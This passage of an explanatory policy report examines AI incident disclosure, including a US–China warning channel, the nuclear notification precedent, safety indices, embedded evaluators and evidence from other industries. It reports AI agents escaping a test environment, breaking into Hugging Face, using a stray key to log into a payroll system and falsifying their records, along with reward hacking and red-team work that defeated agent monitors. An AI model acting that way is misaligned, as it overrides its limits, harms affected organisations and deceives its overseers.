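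The United States and China differed more over what the talks might lead to. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in that governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stan also points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

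An event from the same month shows how much that leaves open. According to 水母网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), which reproduces a Chinese state television report, CNN revealed that an American military analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the intelligence. No agent had escaped and no developer had anything to report, but the ship's country would have wanted to know. The two governments might handle such a case through military channels instead, since they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

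The developers' role is just as unclear. If OpenAI discovered that its agent had entered a Chinese hospital's network, it would not know from the announcement whether to call the hospital, the US government or the Chinese government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two countries would use the mechanism effectively, and The Straits Times identified the lack of private-sector involvement as another gap.

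Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He argued that the two sides must recognise shared vulnerabilities for the mechanism to work, but need not trust each other first. He also argued that named contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures could help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. The history of hotlines between governments supports him on the need for procedures. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

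Trust still affects what each side will put in a warning. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models to copy them. China denied the accusation. A warning detailed enough to be useful would reveal something about what a model can do and where its safeguards failed. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

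### What happened in November

Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

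It is unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood it was already running. But Bessent's wording in November suggests that the work was unfinished, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November that the details were due in the next few days. Officials may have opened the channel before agreeing on what to use it for.

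Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and He attended (聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*). Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentions no major breakthrough.

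Bessent reported the only specific result the next day. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The position goes further than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it concerns how they use AI and gives neither country a reason to warn the other.

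It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Reports by VOA and The Straits Times, along with Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, describe a leaders' meeting at which AI came up, but none describes a separate session, an exchange about recent incidents or an agreed trigger for the channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

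### What smaller states have asked for

Most governments have no frontier developer to question and no summit where they can negotiate a channel, so they have gone to the companies. On 13 October, Singapore's Coordinating Minister for National Security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Australia, by contrast, had learned of the Medicare breach 84 days late.

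Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore on its usual terms, as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. It didn't commit to a deadline. According to The Straits Times, Chris Lehane said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. OpenAI also supported reporting rules in legislation or regulation, and eventually international standards.

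This leaves Singapore to take the next step. If a deadline started when OpenAI became confident, the company would still decide when it started. A deadline that starts at the first reasonable suspicion, as under the EU code, would be closer to what Shanmugam requested.

Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's government that covers technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The agreement could give officials people to call and some practice in reading technical warnings. But it doesn't give Singapore priority access to unreleased models, and an unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

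Australia is working with OpenAI on specific recommendations for a formal reporting protocol, and it also plans to make reporting compulsory. A protocol could fix the simplest failure in the Medicare case by giving OpenAI a staffed contact point to use instead of a public mailbox. It would need to cover other developers as well, since Australia can't know whose agent will be involved in the next incident.

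### Early notice or fuller analysis

Governments differ, as Lehane noted, over how much analysis they want before a warning. The right choice depends on what a delay and a false alarm would each cost. Let p be the probability that a suspected incident is real, D the harm from waiting for the full analysis if it is, and F the cost of a false alarm if it isn't. Immediate notice is better when

pD > (1 − p)F.

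A developer that waits until it is 90% sure is therefore behaving as if a false alarm did nine times as much harm as the delay. That is implausible for most warnings to an affected agency. With a false alarm, the agency might spend an afternoon checking its logs, but a delay could let a real intruder keep using a stolen password for weeks. If the delay would do nine times as much harm as the false alarm, the developer should send the warning once it is 10% sure.

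A false alarm between rival states can do much more harm. Beijing might disconnect a network or prepare to retaliate because of a mistaken American warning. The sender would still reduce F by stating how sure it is. Governments can also ask for a short notice when the sender suspects an incident and an analysis later, as the EU code does, and each can decide in advance how much detail it wants in the first message.

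### What the multilateral arrangements collect

Three existing arrangements could help states exchange information, but none of them is an alarm system.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and what kind of AI system was involved. The OECD separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The login to the payroll company's system would count as a hazard, so the framework covers near misses that SB 53 leaves out. Two governments using these criteria could read each other's reports without arguing about terms. But the framework doesn't require anyone to report, and the OECD's public incident monitor relies on news coverage, so it can't warn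 a government of an incident that is still secret.

The Group of Seven (G7) large democracies has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, called the Hiroshima process. Participating companies answer a standard questionnaire on how they assess risks, secure their systems and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took part in the first round in April 2025. A government can learn from the answers how a company plans to handle an incident, but not that one has happened.

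The third is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods, and in December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their technical staff could judge a warning, and Triolo suggested that existing safety institutions could supply people for the US–China channel. But the network has no rule requiring members to tell one another about incidents, and China was not a founding member.

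### The nuclear precedent

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident gives states a model for a duty to warn. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months after the accident, and it came into force that October. The United States, Russia and China are all parties.

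A state's duty to warn others begins when an accident at a civilian or military reactor, or in certain other nuclear activities, releases radioactive material or is likely to, even if nobody has been hurt. The duty applies only if the release has crossed or could cross a border and could matter for radiation safety in another state.

The state must then notify "forthwith" the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as well as the agency itself. This first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must promptly follow it with any other information it has that could help others limit the damage, including the cause, the quantity released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. It also sends updates as the emergency develops and answers requests for more information.

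The IAEA passes the notification on to parties, its members and other states that may be affected. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all times.

| Feature | 1986 convention | Possible AI equivalent | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual or likely release that could affect another state | Agent has entered, or is likely to enter, systems abroad without permission | Partly: borders are harder to trace online |
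| First message | Nature, time and location | Systems entered, time, credentials or route used | Well |
| Later messages | Cause, spread, protective measures, updates | Cause, other targets, fixes, updates | Well |
| Recipient | Affected states and the IAEA | Affected states and a relay body | Poorly: no such body exists |
| Contact points | Available at all times | The same | Very well |

The two-stage message is the most useful part to copy because it allows both speed and analysis. Contact points are the easiest to copy, since governments could exchange them in a week without agreeing on anything else about AI.

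The trigger for a warning needs more work. The convention covers threatened releases but not near misses that never endanger another country. It also doesn't define how much radiation matters, so the state that had the accident decides. An AI version with equally loose wording would let a government keep quiet about an embarrassing case. It could instead use Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access to a system abroad, which doesn't require an estimate of harm. Investigators may still take days to work out which country a rented server belongs to.

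A relay body would save a lot of effort, because the ten founding members of the institutes' network would need 45 two-way channels to warn one another directly but only ten through a relay. The body would pass on information without needing power over any government. Governments would still make their own decisions, which fits Lindblom's mutual adjustment better than central coordination. Kratsios's objection to global governance might not apply to such a limited body, although the Trump administration has shown no interest in creating one.

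The convention also makes reporting optional for accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar exception for military AI would probably make agreement easier, but it would leave out cases like the merchant ship.

The biggest difference is what governments know about their own industries. They license nuclear reactors and know where each one is, and the convention makes them answer for accidents at private plants as well as their own. A government that doesn't require developers to report incidents can't keep a similar promise about AI agents. Other states would also find it harder to notice that the promise had been broken. Sweden could measure the fallout and infer from the wind where it had come from, while Hugging Face had the attacker's traces on its own servers and still couldn't tell whose agents had left them.

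## How can outsiders tell whether a disclosure is true and complete?

When OpenAI first explained why its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it got their main motive wrong. The public found out because OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' records. Few disclosures are checked this way. Readers can sometimes spot omissions by comparing a document with a list of what it should contain, but checking whether its statements are true usually takes evidence from inside the company.

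### What the indices measure

Two regular surveys use the list method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. One indicator, for example, covers how much data the developer trained its model on. A company gets credit for an indicator only if its disclosure meets written criteria. This was still the latest edition when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October.

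The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Scores fell partly because the index team made the test harder, changing the indicators for the first time and raising the standard for several of them. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the work to the index team in 2025. That probably lowers a company's score, since a company writing its own report can reveal facts it has never published. Companies that stopped disclosing things they used to disclose are better evidence of a real decline.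 AI21 Labs, for instance, reported its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The most worrying result for safety in Wan and colleagues' study is that developers publish plenty of test results but often explain too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the work. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a score reflects memory. Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that hadn't, mostly because they said more about matters such as usage policies. But they chose to sign, so the code may not be the reason. The transparency scores predate both SB 53 and the Commission's enforcement powers, so they can serve as a baseline for judging those rules.

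The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades safety practices more broadly. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using letter grades from A+ (4.3) to F (0).

| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
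| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not assessed | D- |

The three leading companies got their best grades for sharing information. Their worst grades, all D+ or lower, were for existential safety, which includes their plans for keeping control of much more powerful systems. A company can evidently be fairly open about preparations that experts consider poor.

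The reviewers also noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain dangers. Anyone can find changes like this by comparing two versions of a safety framework, if the company publishes both.

But the reviewers worked from public material and a questionnaire that companies filled in about themselves. As eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes, the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. This method can also miss incidents that companies haven't disclosed. When Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the results on 7 July, OpenAI had come first in risk assessment for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. By that date its staff had already caught agents escaping from a test environment,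 four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't made this public, so the reviewers couldn't take it into account.

### Checking the argument and the safeguards

An outsider with access to unpublished material can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR had seen non-public information, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

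The finding means that readers had less reason to accept the conclusion than the report suggested. It doesn't mean that the risk was high, because a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it has gaps. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

METR also tests safeguards by attacking them. According to its list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. A developer may truthfully write "we monitor our agents" in a system card even if agents can easily evade the monitor, and neither index would reveal that.

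### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally. The risk also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs, which a test of the model alone can't show. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo, a safety research organisation, wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in making this argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, since an unreleased model did most of the damage.

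Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. That could ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the inspector isn't a rival. But an inspector that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

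Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, which Reuters describes:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
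- The third tier adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR is the only member so far.

Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

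The ban on sharing architecture details could matter, because a change in a model's internal workings might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The EU's AI Office is supposed to learn of new architectures that materially change the risks, but it gets no separate report on a model that Anthropic never releases. METR may see those models. The AI Office and METR could therefore each find problems that the other would miss, but neither has a published duty to tell the other.

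### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | Subject | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors | Six people for four months; two public reports |
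| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring | Two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; findings for OpenAI and the public |

These details come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

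Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This follows a method Apollo proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Specific claims are useful because evidence can prove them wrong, but an evaluator may never look at problems outside the agreed claims. An agent that uses a stray key to enter a payroll company's system so it can finish its task sooner isn't necessarily subverting its developer. All four claims could therefore be true and the login could still go unreported.

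OpenAI also appears to have more control over the evidence Apollo sees than Anthropic has over what METR sees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI must approve them.

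Apollo's terms, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar Apollo from publishing information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't get the logs, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company block publication of true ones that Apollo can't establish independently.

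In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Slack messages could be especially useful for finding failures to recognize a problem, such as the one before the Hugging Face attack, when some staff knew of the agents' message board but their leaders didn't.

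thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. On the published terms, that seems right. An employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary employee access.

### Who controls the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own assessors, negotiate the assessors' terms and hold the data they need. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

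On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own conditions, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. More than 100 people had already signed a broader open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control. They also want developers not to own evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. Each developer would embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

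A developer can still choose a sympathetic evaluator or a convenient question, but disclosing how much access the evaluator had helps readers judge how much weight to give a clean report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory has a serious hidden problem. If an evaluator who would find such a problem 60% of the time finds nothing, the reader should lower the estimate to 15%. If narrow access means the evaluator would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 26%. Readers can't tell which case they are in if the report omits its access terms.

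An evaluator that needs companies to invite it back also has a reason to go easy on them. In its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried not to encourage comparisons between the several companies it covered, and it called for clearer standards on what future assessors and the public should see. According to a reader's comment on the post, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently. If outsiders don't know who left, they can't treat a company's absence as a warning.

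Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. That may be true of the whole laboratory, but a small team can check one thing well by sampling. If one agent run in 1,000 involves a certain kind of misbehaviour, reading about 3,000 runs chosen at random, or 500 per person, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example. This works only if the team can sample from all the runs and the records are accurate, and some of the agents in the July attack had falsified theirs. The right to choose which records to examine could therefore matter more than a few extra staff.

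Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to show readers why it reached its conclusions. On 5 November METR published a study, separate from the embedded programme, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the study's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had provided test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. But METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted.

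Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He argued that explaining the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. The race models partly support that argument, but readers still have to take METR's word for the most important part of its case. A second evaluator with the same access could check that part without making the method public, which is a good practical reason for the Forum's demand for more than one evaluator.

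### What employees can report

Employees may know things that a developer would never show an evaluator, and SB 53 protects some employees who disclose them. According to Mayer Brown, the protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't stop them from disclosing, or punish them for disclosing, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law on frontier AI. These employees can ask a court for an order against the company. Large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

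Protecting employees who report violations makes the law's other duties easier to enforce. An employee who knows that a large developer skipped a test promised in its published framework can report this with legal protection, even if nothing has gone wrong. The company would get credit for the promise in an index, and an evaluator working on another question might never learn that the test was skipped.

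The protection covers only people in risk-related jobs, so an ordinary software engineer who came across the same fact might have to rely on other employment law. The payroll login probably wouldn't qualify either, since it didn't break any rule in SB 53 or threaten a catastrophe.

Whistleblowers also can't reveal what nobody inside has understood. For example, no one at Anthropic could have reported its three breaches before the company searched its records.

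### What outsiders can find without permission

The researchers who found the wiki incident and those who reported the activity of OpenAI's agents on RubyGems didn't need anything from OpenAI. A developer can't redact such public traces or steer investigators away from them. This makes them useful for exposing omissions, because a single confirmed undisclosed case disproves a claim to have disclosed everything.

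Public traces are much less useful for showing that a disclosure is complete. Agents may leave no public record, or leave one where nobody looks. A trace can also be hard to interpret. In the RubyGems case, only OpenAI had the agents' own records, which might have settled what the agents had tried to do.

Outsiders can also test models once they are available. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who reads in a system card that a model rarely exploits such loopholes can compare that claim with a figure the developer didn't produce.

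Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself and controls the findings. But it is also developing new benchmarks with Nvidia, which could create a conflict of interest, although an Nvidia model did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed. The larger limitation is that Gray Swan can test only models it can access, so the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face would never have appeared on its tracker.

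## Does disclosure change behaviour in other industries?

Even a true and complete disclosure achieves little unless somebody acts differently because of it. The AI disclosure laws are too new to show whether anyone will, but older industries offer some evidence. The most convincing studies compare businesses affected by a new disclosure with similar businesses that weren't, because otherwise researchers can't separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of other changes at the time.

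Three American studies of disclosure have comparison groups. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) covers mines. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) covers press releases about dangerous workplaces. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), the best known of the three, covers hygiene grades in restaurant windows.

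| | Mines | Workplaces | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disclosure | Safety violations repeated in owners' financial reports | Press releases about firms with large fines | Inspection grade on a card in the window |
| Sample and comparison | 2,726 mines whose owners had to report, against 23,533 others | Workplaces near a firm fined just above the publicity threshold, against those near a firm fined just below it | 13,544 Los Angeles restaurants before and after the cards; hospital admissions there and elsewhere in California |
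| Effect | 11% fewer violations found per inspection hour; 13% fewer injuries | 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same sector | Hygiene scores up 5%; effect on illness disputed |
| Who reacted | Investors and mine owners | The firm's peers, where unions were strong | Customers and restaurants |

### Old facts in a new place

In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Congress then required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly companies with publicly traded shares, to list serious safety violations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, most of these companies also had to file a separate notice within four business days.

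This rule revealed almost nothing new, because the mine-safety regulator already put inspection results on its website, usually within 24 hours. This let the researchers measure the effect of showing known facts to a larger audience. The figures in the table come from the working paper *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016), which also explains why the audience mattered. The website listed mines one by one, often under the name of a subsidiary, so an outsider had to work out who owned each mine. The financial reports, which senior managers had to sign, combined the records of each owner's mines and put them in front of investors.

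A company's shares fell 0.41% on average when it filed an imminent-danger notice. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much after such a notice as when the danger order appeared only on the website.

Christensen and colleagues found no shift towards the minor violations that owners didn't have to list, and injuries fell too, which suggests that inspectors hadn't simply become more lenient once their findings had financial consequences. Owners had little new reason to hide ordinary injuries, because the financial reports covered only deaths. The improvement came with lower labour productivity in coal mines, which added costs worth about 0.9% of revenue.

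Frontier developers also depend on investors, but investors may not react the same way. A violation at a mine suggests future fines and closures. When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, investors learn that the developer's safeguards are poor but also that its model is very capable, so some might buy shares.

### One firm's bad publicity

In 2009 the US federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), standardised how it publicised fines. If a firm's fine exceeded a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. It didn't announce the threshold, so a firm fined $41,000 was much like one fined $39,000, except that newspapers were more likely to write about it.

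*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), an earlier draft, sets out the two steps behind the 73% in the table. OSHA's regional offices applied the rule unevenly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. When inspectors later visited other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, they found 0.45 fewer violations on average if the original fine had been above the threshold. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, which is 73% of the 2.36 average near firms fined just below the threshold. The directly observed difference of 0.45 is only 19% of that average. The larger figure is right if the threshold affected other firms only through the press releases, which is plausible because those firms didn't know the threshold existed.

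Serious accidents also became less common at these other workplaces, although that estimate is less precise. In the published article, Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The draft's figure was at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the assumptions.

Firms in other sectors didn't respond to the bad publicity, even when they were nearby. Within the same sector, firms improved only where unions were strong. According to *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), the most likely explanation is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage, which unions help them use.

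Anthropic's search for breaches after OpenAI's announcement probably had a different cause from the improvements Johnson found, though the two look similar. Anthropic looked for the fault that OpenAI had described. The firms near a publicised workplace didn't concentrate on the violations in the press release; if anything, Johnson found a bigger improvement in other violations. These firms seem to have improved to avoid similar publicity. His study is therefore good evidence that publicity deters violations, but weak evidence that firms learn from one another's mistakes.

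AI researchers are hard to replace, so they may have at least as much leverage over their employers as unionised factory workers, but they may have less reason to use it. The factory workers were protecting themselves from injury, whereas the people whose systems an AI agent enters usually work outside the laboratory. A researcher who owns shares in the laboratory may also lose money if it delays a launch.

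### The restaurant result that didn't hold up

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a graded card at its next inspection. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the cards, while others at first let the owners decide.

Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue didn't vary with their hygiene scores. Afterwards, Jin and Leslie found, an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Scores also rose, but this could have come partly from generous inspectors, who became more likely to award a score just above a grade boundary once the public could see the grade. To show that kitchens really were cleaner, Jin and Leslie used hospital records to estimate that the cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

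Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced that result and then showed why it was misleading. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades began, and admissions had been falling since the peak in 1994. They applied the original method to Southern California's other counties, where restaurant grading hadn't changed, and found the same "effect".

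Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The critics' answer, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), is more convincing. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed benefit appeared across all of Southern California within the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch, and reforms to the egg supply followed.

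Ho and colleagues did not recheck the findings on scores and revenue, but without the hospital evidence, nobody can tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. New York City's later grades look more promising. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. That comparison also depends on nothing else having changed in the city at the same time.

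Meanwhile, the 20% figure had become influential. Nearly 30 places worldwide adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie's article, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. AI grades could mislead people in a similar way. If evaluators score generously near a grade boundary, a laboratory's published score can improve without its models becoming safer. Grades need to be checked against an outcome that neither the laboratory nor the grader controls, such as intrusions that affected parties detect themselves.

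### When the victim isn't a customer

Restaurant grades let diners eat elsewhere, but disclosure gives no such choice to the payroll company whose system an AI agent entered, because it never dealt with the developer. Pollution is a closer comparison because it can also harm people who never dealt with the polluter. Ohio required factories and other facilities to put visible signs at every point where they release polluted water. According to a preliminary paper, *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?*, violations fell by about a third and discharges by about 8% compared with what would have happened without the signs.

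An equivalent for AI would be a reliable label that shows the websites an agent visits who is running that agent. With such a label, Hugging Face and the German wiki's moderator would have known whom to call. But it wouldn't have stopped an agent that removed it.

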